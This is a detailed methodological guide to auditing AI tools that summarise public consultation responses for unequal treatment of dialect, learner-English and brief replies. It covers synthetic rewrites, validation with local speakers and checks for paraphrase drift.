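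For a Scottish council, the program would be only a starting point. It implements 44 grammatical features of Scottish English, 80% of those in the catalogue, but none of the ten groups of speakers who checked the rules was Scottish. It also omits dialect vocabulary, because the researchers found no systematic rules for it. Version D changes the forms of words but not the grammar. To change both, an auditor could apply the program's grammatical rules and then substitute words from a list agreed with local speakers. Those speakers should also choose the spellings, because the catalogue derives from interviews, and linguists may spell dialect differently from the people who speak it.

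Some dialect rules can change the meaning for a reader who doesn't know the dialect. One replaces "will" with "would", so "I will use the night bus" becomes "I would use the night bus", which makes a firm intention sound conditional. Another changes "more serious" to "much serious", which weakens the comparison. If the summary reports a weaker opinion, the auditor cannot easily tell whether the tool misread the dialect or the rule altered the claim. It is safer to switch off these rules in the main comparison and test them separately.

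### Learner errors and plain language

Low fluency can mean frequent mistakes, or a small vocabulary and simple sentences. The two often occur together in real writing, but an audit should put them in separate rewrites because they test different abilities in the model.

Rules work well for producing errors. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) uses a program that finds places where a mistake could occur from the parts of speech. The program randomly picks a type of error, favouring those learners make more often, and inserts the wrong form. The errors involve determiners, prepositions, verbs or spelling. For example, it might change the verb "talked" to "talking" or "talks". It can put errors in 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of words, while collections of learner writing typically have errors in 10–20%. Version L has five errors for A's 32 words, or 16%.

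Matching the error frequencies in real learner writing is worth the effort because programs that shuffle or replace words at random produce less realistic errors, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Grammar Error Correction* (2020). Learners' errors also depend on their first language. *RILEC* (2026), a study of English written by Russian speakers, compiles a dictionary from corrected texts and applies the corrections in reverse, so where a teacher replaced a wrong word with the right one, the program can put the wrong one back. A council with a large Polish-speaking population could build a similar dictionary from Polish learners' writing instead of using a general mixture of errors.

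A language model can also insert errors if it is given a suitable error profile. *Enhancing Arabic Automated Essay Scoring with Synthetic Data and Error Injection* (2025) measured how often different errors occurred at each proficiency level, then prompted GPT-4o with the errors to add and an example of each kind.

*On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020) samples errors in the ordinary way and also searches for the ones that harm a model's performance most. Such a search is good for finding weaknesses, but it cannot show how much worse a model performs on a typical learner's writing, so an audit of unequal treatment needs errors at their usual frequency.

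Kim, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others*, added language errors to comments sent to US federal agencies and found that the errors made almost no difference to summaries. Their program inserted misspellings and mistakes in capitalisation, articles, prepositions, plurals and verb forms, and they reviewed the results by hand. The rate was 2–2.5 errors per 100 words, compared with about four for native English writers and about seven for second-language writers in research they cite.

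The low error rate kept every comment easy to understand, but it would barely test short consultation answers, because a 32-word reply would contain less than one added error on average and many replies would not change at all. The cited rate of seven errors per 100 words is also lower than the 10–20% reported for learner corpora, possibly because researchers count errors differently. Instead of choosing between these figures, the auditor can count the errors in a sample of real responses to the council.

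Kim and colleagues note that their method does not test vocabulary, organisation or the depth of an argument. Macharla Vasu and colleagues did almost the reverse. Their instruction for "non-native" academic English asks for a narrower vocabulary, a smaller stock of conventional phrases and less varied sentence structure, and it forbids spelling mistakes and obvious grammatical errors. In one passage, the native-style rewrite says a task "is no straightforward matter", and the non-native one says it "is difficult". A night-bus version on the same principle might read:

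> Please do not stop the night bus. The cleaners at the hospital work at night. They finish work at two in the morning. They do not have money to go home by taxi.

It has 33 words, one more than A, and no mistakes. The vocabulary is more basic, "work" appears twice, and A's long second sentence has become three short ones. "Do not have money" may be slightly stronger than "can't afford", so the auditor should mark it as doubtful.

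If the model misses the theme "cost of taxis" in L, the misspelling "aford" or the broken grammar may be the cause. If it misses the theme in the plain version, spelling and grammar are not the cause, and the model may depend on words such as "afford" to identify the theme. Correcting spelling before analysis might therefore help with L but not with the plain version.

### What counts as a change of length

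Length can change in three ways, and only two of them can leave the opinion intact. The auditor can cut spare words, as in version S, or cut reasons, which changes the opinion. The auditor can also add words without adding content:

> I am writing to you about the night bus. My request is that you please keep the night bus running. The cleaners at the hospital don't finish their shift until two in the morning, which is when their work ends. They can't afford to pay for a taxi to get home, because a taxi costs more than they can pay.

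This version has 60 words, almost twice as many as A, but each addition repeats something already in A. Padding a text can easily add new content. For example, "They have no safe way home" introduces safety, so the tool might assign the response another theme. An auditor who asks a language model for a long version should therefore tell it to restate only the listed claims, without adding examples, consequences or extra reasons.

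Comparing S, A and the long version also helps to show whether residents get less attention when they write briefly or too much when they add words. Comparing only S with the long version would show a gap but not which of these effects produced it.

### Instructing a language model

The simplest instruction tells the model what sort of person to imitate. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, used one to rewrite US consumer complaints before three AI systems chose a remedy for each. It specified an age, a type of place, an education level and a socioeconomic status, and told the model to keep every fact. The rewrites changed many properties at once. Among versions of the same complaint, the assigned profile accounted for 73% of the variation in measured vocabulary, 71% in formality, 58% in grammar and 37% in politeness. It also accounted for 22% of the variation in the measured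 quality of the argument, which ideally would not have changed.

An instruction like that can help to test the overall effect of a writing style associated with a group. It cannot isolate dialect or fluency. Macharla Vasu and colleagues avoided general imitation because it could bring out stereotypes, and instead listed the linguistic features that the model should change. A similar instruction for version D might be:

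> Write a reply to a council consultation that makes every claim in the list below, in the order given, and no others.
>
> Write in Scottish dialect, as a fluent adult might. Use forms such as "cannae", "tae" and "hame" for about one word in four. Do not add mistakes, slang or jokes.
>
> Keep all names, numbers and times. Express each claim as firmly and politely as the list does. Write between 29 and 35 words. Return only the reply.

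To make version A, the auditor changes only the middle paragraph to ask for fluent standard English without dialect forms, so that both texts go through the same rewriting process. A rule-based program can instead make D directly from A, because it changes only the features the auditor selected.

The instruction sets the target word count at A's length, give or take about 10%. The proportion of dialect forms comes from the example, where eight of 32 words change, but local responses would be a better basis. The instruction leaves out the writer's job and income because including them might lead the model to invent opinions to match.

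### Why one rewriting model is not enough

Two models given the same instructions write differently. Priest had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrite every complaint in 36 styles. One of the systems under test estimated the probability that a complaint deserved money. The choice of rewriting model accounted for about 47% of the variation in that probability between versions of the same complaint, while style effects that appeared with both models accounted for only about 1.6%. An auditor who uses only one rewriting model could easily mistake the effect of that model's own writing style for an effect of register.

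Each model should write every version of every seed. If one model wrote version A and the other wrote version D, a difference between the models would look like an effect of dialect. With two models, 200 seeds and five versions, the audit needs 2,000 texts. The auditor should report the dialect effect separately for each model, because if it appears with only one, the dialect itself may not be the cause.

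It also helps to ask each model for two independent texts in the same register. In Priest's study, another 39% of the variation could have come from accidents of wording or from style effects that differed between the two models. The design could not separate the two because each model wrote each complaint only once in each style. Extra texts for a quarter of the seeds would give an auditor some idea of how much variation comes from accidents of wording.

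Macharla Vasu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 for all their rewrites. Every AI reviewer therefore saw the same texts, so differences between reviewers did not come from the rewriting. But the study did not test whether another rewriting model would have produced the same results.

The model under audit should not write any of the test texts. A model may process its own phrasing more easily or favour it, and earlier research cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that models used as judges can prefer text from their own model family. A model that interprets a dialect poorly may also write a mild form of it that the same model can process easily. Either problem could hide a penalty that real dialect writers face.

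Priest acknowledges this weakness. GPT-4o-mini both wrote complaints and decided them, and each GPT model decided only its own rewrites, so comparing the two models mixes differences in writing with differences in judgment. Kim and colleagues separated the roles more carefully by not testing the models they used to rate writing quality and help remove personal details.

This separation is difficult for some pipelines. Canada's pipeline used models from four developers, so an auditor would have to find rewriting models from other developers. The auditor might get better dialect text from people who speak the dialect or from rule-based rewriting.

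### Changing one property, then combining them

Changing one property at a time shows which one caused a lost theme. *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (2025), a study of machine translation, goes as far as making a separate copy of the data for each type of error (article, preposition and noun number), with one error per sentence where possible. Most consultation audits don't need that much detail at first. Separate versions for dialect, errors, vocabulary and length should be enough, and the auditor can split errors into types if the tool does badly on L.

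Adding a version that is both short and in dialect completes a factorial design, which tests every combination of the chosen properties. Here the four versions are A, D, S and the short dialect one. Suppose the tool assigns the right theme to this many of the 200 seeds:

| | Normal length | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 180 | 172 |
| Dialect | 170 | 150 |

Dialect alone reduces the number of correct themes by ten, and brevity alone reduces it by eight. The tool gets 150 themes right for the short dialect version, 12 fewer than the 162 expected if the two effects added up. This interaction is a further penalty of six percentage points for writing briefly in dialect.

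Each extra property doubles the number of versions, so adding learner errors to this design would require eight versions. The auditor can save money by testing single changes on all the seeds and combinations on fewer. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested proficiency and confidence separately on 504 papers, then combined them on 126. Using fewer seeds makes an interaction harder to detect, because its estimate combines four uncertain results. If the department already knows that many of its respondents write short answers in dialect, the auditor should test that combination on all the seeds.

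### Checking that the register changed

A model may ignore part of an instruction, and a rule may find nowhere to apply. The auditor should therefore measure the versions before running the pipeline. Simple counts are enough for the example set:

| Check | A | B | D | L | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 32 | 32 | 32 | 30 | 18 |
| Dialect forms | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Learner errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
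| Average words per sentence | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 9 |

Each version should change the intended count and keep the other counts close to those for A. L is two words shorter because it lacks two articles, but that difference is too small to matter here. An ordinary spellchecker would flag "hame" and "cannae" as errors, so it needs a list of the dialect forms before it can be used to measure D's fluency.

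To compare vocabulary, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD), which estimates how far a text runs on average before its words become too repetitive. MTLD was 63.9 for native-style rewrites, 60.8 for the original papers and 58.0 for non-native-style rewrites. The native-style texts also used more advanced words and scored higher on the Gunning Fog index, which combines sentence length with the share of complex words. MTLD is unreliable for a text of 32 words, so an auditor of short responses should pool all the versions written in the same register before calculating it.

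The same study shows why properties that a rewrite should leave unchanged also need checking. Native-style rewrites contained 2.3 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and the non-native rewrites. The instruction had asked for a wider range of expressions of certainty and doubt, which apparently led to more hedges as well. The difference is small, but it would make it harder to tell whether a consultation tool was responding to fluency or to hedging.

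Comparing rewrites with real texts can reveal whether they exaggerate a register. In a separate comparison of confident and cautious writing, the cautious rewrites had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the original submitted papers, while the confident rewrites had 0.8. The rewriting had clearly changed the register, but most of the gap between the versions came from the hedges added to the cautious one. For a consultation, the auditor could require each rewrite's counts to fall within the range found in, say, nine out of ten real responses in that register.

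A rewrite can also differ too subtly from the original to test for unequal treatment. In the non-native rewrites used by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, two-thirds of the sentences were identical to the originals. To check that the difference was still detectable, they told the AI reviewers to give substantial weight to writing style, and four of the six then significantly favoured the native-style papers. Speakers of the dialect could do a similar check in a consultation audit by sorting unlabelled versions into registers. If they cannot tell D from A, a finding of equal treatment is only weak evidence about how the tool handles dialect.

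The auditor should set the acceptable ranges in advance and replace any version that falls outside them before seeing the pipeline's output for it. An auditor who replaces versions afterwards could, even unintentionally, keep the texts that give the expected result.

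## Whether synthetic dialect text stands for real writers

Version D of the night-bus opinion has eight dialect forms in 32 words, and no resident wrote it. If a consultation tool assigns D the wrong theme, that error may not show that people who write in Scottish dialect are at a disadvantage, because the tool may be reacting to dialect that is heavier or odder than anything residents send. If the synthetic dialect is too mild, the tool may handle it well and still mishandle real responses.

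The evidence on this problem comes from studies of chatbots, hypothetical housing and court decisions, and general text generation, not from consultations. It shows how synthetic dialect differs from what speakers write, but not how much those differences affect the results of a consultation pipeline.

### How synthetic dialect goes wrong

The most obvious fault in synthetic dialect text is too many features in one sentence. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) used the rule-based program Multi-VALUE to rewrite questions for a shopping chatbot. Some of the Appalachian English versions had so many changes that the researchers no longer considered them equivalent to the originals and generated new ones. Many Chicano English versions came out identical to the standard English. The program's catalogue lists 76 features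 that occur at least rarely in Appalachian English and only 32 for Chicano English, so a comparison of the two dialects would partly measure how many features linguists had recorded for each.

Language models don't always exaggerate dialect. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models to write interviews and tweets in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammar. They counted seven grammatical features in the models' text and in real interviews and tweets. For two of these features, the table gives the number of sentences per 10,000 that contained each one.

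| Writer | "Ain't", interviews | Double negatives, interviews | "Ain't", tweets | Double negatives, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85 | 515 | 242 | 250 |
| Gemma 2 | 254 | 188 | 202 | 72 |
| Llama 3 | 159 | 231 | 881 | 267 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 23 | 116 | 205 |

The models underused most features, but Llama put "ain't" into tweets more than three times as often as people did. A simple count of dialect forms, like the one used to check version D, could therefore look right even if a text overused one feature and underused another.

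Synthetic text can also combine dialect features differently from the way people do. Dunlap and McCoy found that in the interviews none of the three models used "ain't" after "he" or "she", although people did. A Scottish version might combine "fit", which means "what" in the north-east, with "cannae", which is more typical of Glasgow and Edinburgh than of Aberdeen, where people often write "canna". Both words are authentic, but few residents would use both. An auditor can easily make this mistake without using a language model, by compiling a word list from several parts of Scotland.

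Synthetic dialect text can also go wrong by putting speech into formal writing. People adjust their language to the reader, and a reply to a council is more like an email to an official than a chat with a neighbour. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans which variety software should use in different situations. They preferred mainstream English for completing their own emails, but were more willing to let the software adapt to the variety they were using in text messages. A Scottish resident who says "runnin" may likewise write "running" to the council but keep "cannae". Version D, which spells both words as she pronounces them, may represent how she talks better than how she writes.

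An auditor who tests only one variety can also draw the wrong conclusion about how models treat a whole group. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) compared Nigerian Pidgin with Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in formal settings. Ten language models read the same statements in each variety and judged the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with standard American English, the models on average gave negative adjectives such as "corrupt" roughly 13% more probability after Pidgin and roughly 15% less after Nigerian Standard English.

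These differences were only modestly larger than those the researchers got by swapping trivial statements, such as liking red or liking blue. A language model also wrote both Nigerian versions, and two Nigerian speakers checked them. The models under test predicted the Nigerian Standard English more easily than the American standard. Abdullah and Orji attribute this to its formal, near-standard spelling, but models may also predict text more easily when another model wrote it, which could explain part of the favourable result.

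Much of the dialect text online is a poor guide to how people write every day. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had three native speakers of African American English judge web pages from C4, a collection used to train language models. Of the pages they thought contained features of the dialect, the speakers judged 51% unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be by a human, and others came from companies' social media accounts. Song lyrics were also common. A language model that learned the dialect from such pages may imitate advertising or song lyrics when an auditor asks it for a consultation letter about a bus service.

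### Matched tweets, and two kinds of validity

Much of the research on dialect and language models uses tweets, partly because of an influential study by Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. The study adapted the Montreal matched-guise experiment, in which listeners rated the same speaker twice without knowing it, and tested 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The researchers placed tweets in African American English and in standard English into sentences such as "A person who says … tends to be", then compared the probabilities each model assigned to possible next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

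Hofmann and colleagues ran the test in two settings. In the meaning-matched setting, they paired each of 2,019 tweets in African American English with a standard English translation. The two texts should express the same thing, so this setting is meant to isolate the effect of the language. In the unmatched setting, they used a random sample of 2,000 tweets in the two varieties, on any subject. That is closer to what speakers experience, since dialect and topic often go together, but like the comparison of real responses in Canada, it cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of content.

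Results in the two settings were broadly consistent. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted defendants who wrote in African American English 68.7% of the time and those who wrote in standard English 62.1% of the time. Text with more dialect features produced stronger stereotypes, so an auditor who doubles the density of those features in synthetic text may also increase the penalty.

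Later studies found the same prejudice in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the tweet pairs to Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. The models generally rated the African American English tweets as less intelligent and more aggressive, especially when given both tweets at once. Abdullah and Orji used 260 of the same pairs in their American comparison and again found more negative associations. Because both studies reused the pairs, they extend the finding to more models but not to other texts.

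Harvey and colleagues argue that the pairs lack *substantive validity*, meaning they do not measure what an auditor wants to measure. Online workers translated the tweets under instructions to correct punctuation, expand acronyms and remove emoticons, so the standard versions are more formal as well as less dialectal. The workers also removed swearing that the instructions told them to keep. In over 10% of cases, the original contained more swear words than its translation. One tweet ended with an insult and a wish that men would "die real slow", but its translation ended "What do you think?" A model could reasonably rate the tweet's writer as ruder than the translator.

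For these pairs, Hofmann and colleagues go too far in stating that any difference in a model's predictions must come from the dialect. But the criticism does not overturn their main finding, because the unmatched tweets involved no translation and gave similar results. They also tested eight dialect features separately, and every one evoked stereotypes, a result that is hard to attribute to swearing.

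The second objection concerns *ecological validity*, the extent to which a result carries over to the real situation. A model's verdict on the author of a tweet in an imaginary murder trial is weak evidence of how well a shopping chatbot answers questions or how well a model maps themes. One model might associate the writer of version D with laziness and still assign "cost of taxis" correctly. Another might have no such prejudice but miss the theme because it did not understand "cannae".

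Harvey and colleagues propose auditing the chatbot people actually use. The auditor collects the kinds of questions its users ask, rewrites them in several dialects, sends every version to the chatbot, and compares the quality of the answers. They tried this on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, with 720 versions of questions that Amazon had published. Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard English.

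Much of the failure came from one grammatical pattern. When a product question omitted the verb "is", as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus searched for other products in 25 of 36 cases instead of answering. When the verb was present, it answered incorrectly in only 6 of 108 cases. This is more useful to Amazon than a general finding of bias, because its engineers can train the chatbot on that pattern.

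The night-bus audit meets part of the ecological standard because its seed opinions come from responses to the consultation and it measures how the council's own tool treats them. Its weak point is the wording of the dialect versions. Harvey and colleagues consider text from speakers the gold standard and accept a validated, rule-based program as a substitute when speakers are too expensive. They advise against using language models to write dialect because earlier studies found that models exaggerate it.

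### How speakers rate model-written dialect

That advice may be too sweeping. Sandoval and colleagues recruited 228 Black Americans to judge text in a blind test. Each judge saw the beginning of a real person's interview answer or tweet, followed by an ending from either that person or a model. The models had received two to five examples of real African American English. The judges rated statements about each ending from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

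| Writer of the ending | Contains dialect features, interviews | Mocks the dialect, interviews | Contains dialect features, tweets | Mocks the dialect, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.18 | −0.88 | −0.57 | −0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.18 | −0.57 | 0.99 | −0.57 |
| Llama 3 | 0.86 | −0.46 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Mixtral | 0.72 | −0.74 | 0.66 | −0.20 |

The judges generally found the models' text at least as authentic as the real speech, which surprised the researchers. But a higher score is not better for an audit, because it can mean the model has overdone the dialect. GPT-4o-mini probably did, since it scored 1.18 for dialect features while real interviews scored 0.18. On average, the judges also slightly agreed that Llama's tweets mocked the dialect. This was the only mockery rating that differed significantly from the rating for real text. The real tweets scored below zero for dialect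 features, which is another reason not to base a dialect response on tweets.

These ratings seem to conflict with Dunlap and McCoy's finding that models underuse the dialect's grammar. But the prompts differed, because Dunlap and McCoy gave their models no examples. The judges may also have noticed slang and spelling, which a count of seven grammatical features leaves out. Mixtral, for instance, wrote "tuh" for "to" and "ah" for "I" in one ending that a judge found strongly mocking. A model can apparently exaggerate a dialect's spelling while underusing its grammar in the same text.

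Realism ratings are less informative when raters have no real writing for comparison. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), native speakers of African American English scored one model-based converter 7.97 out of 10 for realism and an earlier one 7.62. They preferred the newer converter 74–79% of the time. This shows which converter is better, but an auditor cannot tell how close either comes to real writing, because both started from sentences by GPT-4 and the test included no text written by a speaker of the dialect.

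Rewarding a model for using dialect features doesn't guarantee that speakers will recognise its text as dialect. In *DiaLLM* (2026), two annotators for each variety compared model-written Indian, British and Australian English. For the Indian and British varieties, they usually found text from a model trained on the dialect more dialectal than text from an ordinary model. But they also judged text that was more natural and had more contractions to be more dialectal than text from a method that rewarded dialect features.

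The available evidence suggests that another language model would be a poor judge of dialect text, although it would be cheaper than asking speakers. *Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.54 between Gemini 2's fluency ratings and native speakers' ratings of Lanna, a northern Thai dialect. *DialectLLM* (2026) likewise found model judges inadequate for rating generated dialect, even with human annotations as a reference. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would need speakers' ratings to find out.

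### Text by speakers or controlled text

Some researchers argue that only text written by a dialect's speakers can show how a system treats them. The best experimental support comes from *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024). The team used rules to insert features of African American English into reasoning problems, at densities from zero to the maximum, and models generally did worse as the density rose. But even at the maximum, the drop was usually far smaller than when people rewrote the problems in the dialect. Only the smallest model, Phi-3-Mini, did worse on the rule-based text than on the human rewrites. An auditor who used rules alone would have seriously underestimated the problem for the other models.

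However, this doesn't prove that the extra drop came from dialect. The people who rewrote the problems may also have changed the content, just as the workers who translated the tweets changed their tone. Real parallel texts usually differ in content as well as dialect. A resident who writes to the council once in dialect and again in standard English may think of a new argument the second time. So an auditor who uses text written by dialect speakers can test the tool on writing closer to what it will receive, but will find it harder to identify which part of that writing causes a failure.

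The opposing position is that only controlled text can isolate a cause. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) uses such text to study annotation, in which a model answers set questions about a text. This task resembles theme mapping. The researchers wrote 35 pairs of short texts with identical content, adding features of African American English from a documented list to one text in each pair. They collected 144,402 responses from 19 models. Only the dialect can explain a difference within a pair. But all the responses concern the same 35 dialect texts, and rerunning the models cannot correct the results if those texts are unrepresentative.

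Language models split words into pieces before processing them, and an unfamiliar spelling often produces more or different pieces. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) found that synthetic changes broadly reproduced the splitting that real dialect text causes. This gives some support for using synthetic text to study unusual spellings, but it doesn't show that a model will interpret the two kinds of text in the same way, or that a resident would write the synthetic text.

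The night-bus audit needs both kinds of text. The council needs residents' own writing to learn whether they lose influence, and synthetic text, where the auditor controls the wording, to learn which features the tool mishandles. The Rufus audit shows the value of that control, since a collection of natural questions might never have revealed that the missing verb was responsible. It makes sense to test all 200 seeds with synthetic versions and have dialect speakers write a smaller set, which the auditor can use to check whether the synthetic result is believable.

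### Validating the dialect versions

The auditor could begin with 50 of the 200 seeds and ten local people who write in the dialect at least sometimes. Each writer receives five lists of claims and, for each list, writes to the council as they normally would, with no instruction to use dialect. They then rewrite each reply in standard English, and someone else checks both texts against the list of claims. If most writers use no dialect in their first replies, version D would represent a kind of response that the council rarely receives.

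The auditor should next compare how often dialect features appear in the synthetic text and in a relevant corpus, as Dunlap and McCoy did with interviews and tweets. Here the best corpus is earlier responses to the same council. Suppose the auditor finds 60 with at least one listed dialect form, and they average 1.5 forms per 32 words. Version D has eight, more than five times as many, so the auditor should write a lighter version and keep D as a test of heavy dialect. Even 1.5 may be too high for dialect writers in general, because the search left out responses with none of the listed forms. The auditor should also note which forms occur together, to avoid mixing Aberdeen forms with Glasgow ones.

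Dunlap and McCoy checked their detectors on about 500 hand-labelled sentences, then used them to count features automatically. A council with only 60 relevant responses can count the features by hand.

Other local speakers then rate the texts without knowing who or what wrote them. The set should include the speakers' replies, the synthetic versions, some standard English and a few deliberate exaggerations. If raters cannot pick out the exaggerations, their approval of version D means little. They can use the −2 to +2 scale to rate their agreement with three statements about each text: someone from this area might send it to the council, it has more dialect than a real reply would, and it mocks people who write this way.

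At least three people should rate each text. Judging by its totals, the study by Sandoval and colleagues used about one judge per text, which is enough to compare models but not to decide whether to discard a particular version. The raters should not all be linguists. Deas and colleagues chose annotators with a background in linguistics and acknowledge that these annotators may not represent the wider community. The three annotators agreed fairly well on whether a native speaker had written a text (kappa 0.62), but no better than chance on whether it was stereotyping (−0.02). Averaging the ratings would hide that disagreement, so the auditor should read every objection and rewrite the text if the rater gives a plausible reason.

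The final check compares the direction of the effect in the synthetic and speaker-written sets. Suppose that, for the 50 shared seeds, the tool assigns the right theme to 45 standard and 40 dialect versions in the synthetic set, and to 45 and 42 in the speaker-written set. The effects are −0.10 and −0.06, so both sets show a penalty for dialect. The effects differ by only two opinions, too few to show that synthetic text exaggerates the penalty.

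| Speakers' text | Synthetic text | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Penalty | The tool probably handles the dialect worse. Synthetic versions can help to find the features responsible. |
| Penalty | No penalty | The synthetic versions may lack something that matters, such as local vocabulary, or the speakers' pairs may differ in content. |
| No penalty | Penalty | The synthetic versions may be a caricature. The auditor should repeat the test at a realistic density. |
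| No penalty | No penalty | There is no evidence of a penalty, although 50 seeds could easily miss a modest one. |

If the synthetic results disagree with the results from speakers, the auditor should not pool them. Pooling 200 synthetic results with 50 from speakers would let the less realistic text dominate the average.

### Consent, payment and the risk of stereotyping

The council should pay writers and raters for their work, which is skilled. Sandoval and colleagues obtained informed consent and paid two and a half times the US federal minimum wage. Before agreeing, writers in a consultation audit need to know which companies' models will process their text, how long the council will keep it and whether it might publish examples. The council should also be careful about reusing earlier responses, because people who wrote in about a bus may not have agreed to have their replies used in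 tests. The auditor can count dialect forms without copying anyone's reply into the audit, and should leave out people who opted out of AI analysis.

Harvey and colleagues accept synthetic dialect partly because external auditors often lack money. They do not think developers should use it in place of human participants while designing a system. By that standard, a government department testing its own tool before a national launch has little excuse for not recruiting dialect speakers, since it can pay them more easily than an outside auditor can.

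Synthetic dialect can also insult the people it is supposed to represent. When Dunlap and McCoy asked models to speak as an African American from a given city, their stories often featured absent fathers, poverty and gangs. The instruction for version D leaves out the writer's background, so the model has much less opportunity to invent such details, though it could still produce mocking spellings. The people who rated the versions should also approve any that the council prints in its report.

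Harvey and colleagues argue that an audit using synthetic dialect text can show bias against text in that dialect, but not against the people who speak it. If the night-bus auditor has tested only synthetic versions, the council can report that its tool loses themes in text with certain Scottish features. To report that the tool disadvantages Scottish residents, the council needs evidence from those residents' own writing.

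## Checking that the opinion survived the rewriting

A dialect version can pass for a local resident's writing and still express a different opinion from its seed. Such an unintended change of meaning during rewriting is called paraphrase drift. If version D has lost the point about taxi fares, the tool is right to leave out the theme "cost of taxis", but the audit will record an error. The auditor therefore has to compare every version with the seed's list of claims before running the pipeline.

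### How the meaning can change

| Kind of drift | Before | After | Possible effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reason | They don't finish until two in the morning, and they can't afford a taxi. | They dinnae finish until two in the mornin. | "Cost of taxis" disappears |
| Added reason | They can't afford a taxi. | They cannae afford a taxi, an it isnae safe tae walk. | The response gains the theme "safety" |
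| Changed amount | They don't finish until two in the morning. | They dinnae finish until ten at night. | The case for a night bus looks weaker |
| Weaker certainty | They can't afford a taxi. | They maybe cannae afford a taxi. | The summary describes a possible problem |
| Stronger certainty | The cleaners may have to quit. | The cleaners will hae tae quit. | The summary reports a definite loss of staff |
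| Changed request | Please keep the night bus running. | Please run the night bus later. | The response counts as a comment on the timetable |
| Reversed negation | They can't afford a taxi. | They can afford a taxi. | The reason now supports ending the bus |

An opinion's meaning can change in rewriting even if every version has between 29 and 35 words. The length requirement may cause changes, because a model that leaves out one reason can add a made-up one to reach 29 words.

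How often drift occurs depends on how strictly the auditor defines it. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) rewrote people's messages to chatbots in the voices of invented users. A language model judged that 96.6% of the rewritten conversations preserved the user's intent. That check was lenient about added details, so the researchers also labelled each message more strictly, as having the same request, added content, dropped content or changed scope. Only about three in four messages kept exactly the same request, though nearly all kept its core. An audit of themes needs the stricter standard, because a rewrite can keep a resident's core request but drop the reason for it.

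The auditor also has to decide whether a change in certainty counts as a change of opinion. The instructions to human annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as the same factual claim in a different tone. That rule may suit a study of fact-checking, but in a consultation it would let through a version that turned firm opposition into mild doubt. The auditor's instructions should therefore list certainty as a separate item to check.

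Some drift can be prevented. Doan and colleagues' program hides numbers, quotations and web links from the rewriting model, restores them afterwards, and retries any rewrite that has lost one. This would protect prices and route numbers, but a program that recognised only digits would miss "two in the morning", and even a protected number can end up attached to the wrong claim.

### When drift looks like bias

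Suppose the tool treats both registers identically. It includes the cleaners' argument in the summary for 60% of versions that give the reason, and for 30% of those that have lost it. All 200 A versions keep the reason, but 10% of the D versions lose it:

inclusion for A = 60%

inclusion for D = 0.90 × 60% + 0.10 × 30% = 57%

Drift alone has produced a gap of 3 percentage points, which the auditor would report as a penalty for dialect. More generally, the false gap is

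drift gap = d_D × h_D − d_A × h_A

where d is the share of versions in a register that have drifted, and h is the average change in inclusion when a version drifts. In the example, h is −30 percentage points in both registers.

| Share of A versions that lose the reason | Share of D versions that lose it | Gap from drift alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | −3.0 points |
| 4% | 10% | −1.8 points |
| 10% | 10% | 0 |

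When rewriting drops reasons at the same rate in both registers, individual pairs still differ, but the differences average out, so this kind of drift mostly adds noise. It can also dilute a real effect, because a tool cannot overlook a reason that is missing from both texts.

Equal rates of drift don't guarantee a fair comparison if the kinds of drift differ. If A versions tend to lose reasons and D versions tend to gain them, the added reasons could hide a real dialect penalty. Doan and colleagues found that text moved further from the original as the rewriting model received more information about the user's style, which gives some reason to expect unequal drift. Writing in Scottish dialect requires a bigger change than writing in standard English, so the model has more opportunities to alter something else.

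### Why similar embeddings are weak evidence

The check that needs the least computing power embeds each version and rejects any whose cosine similarity to A falls below a threshold. Embeddings have trouble with negation, which can also distort the Canadian coverage scores. None of the evidence on this check or its alternatives comes from consultation responses, but the trouble with negation is general enough to matter here.

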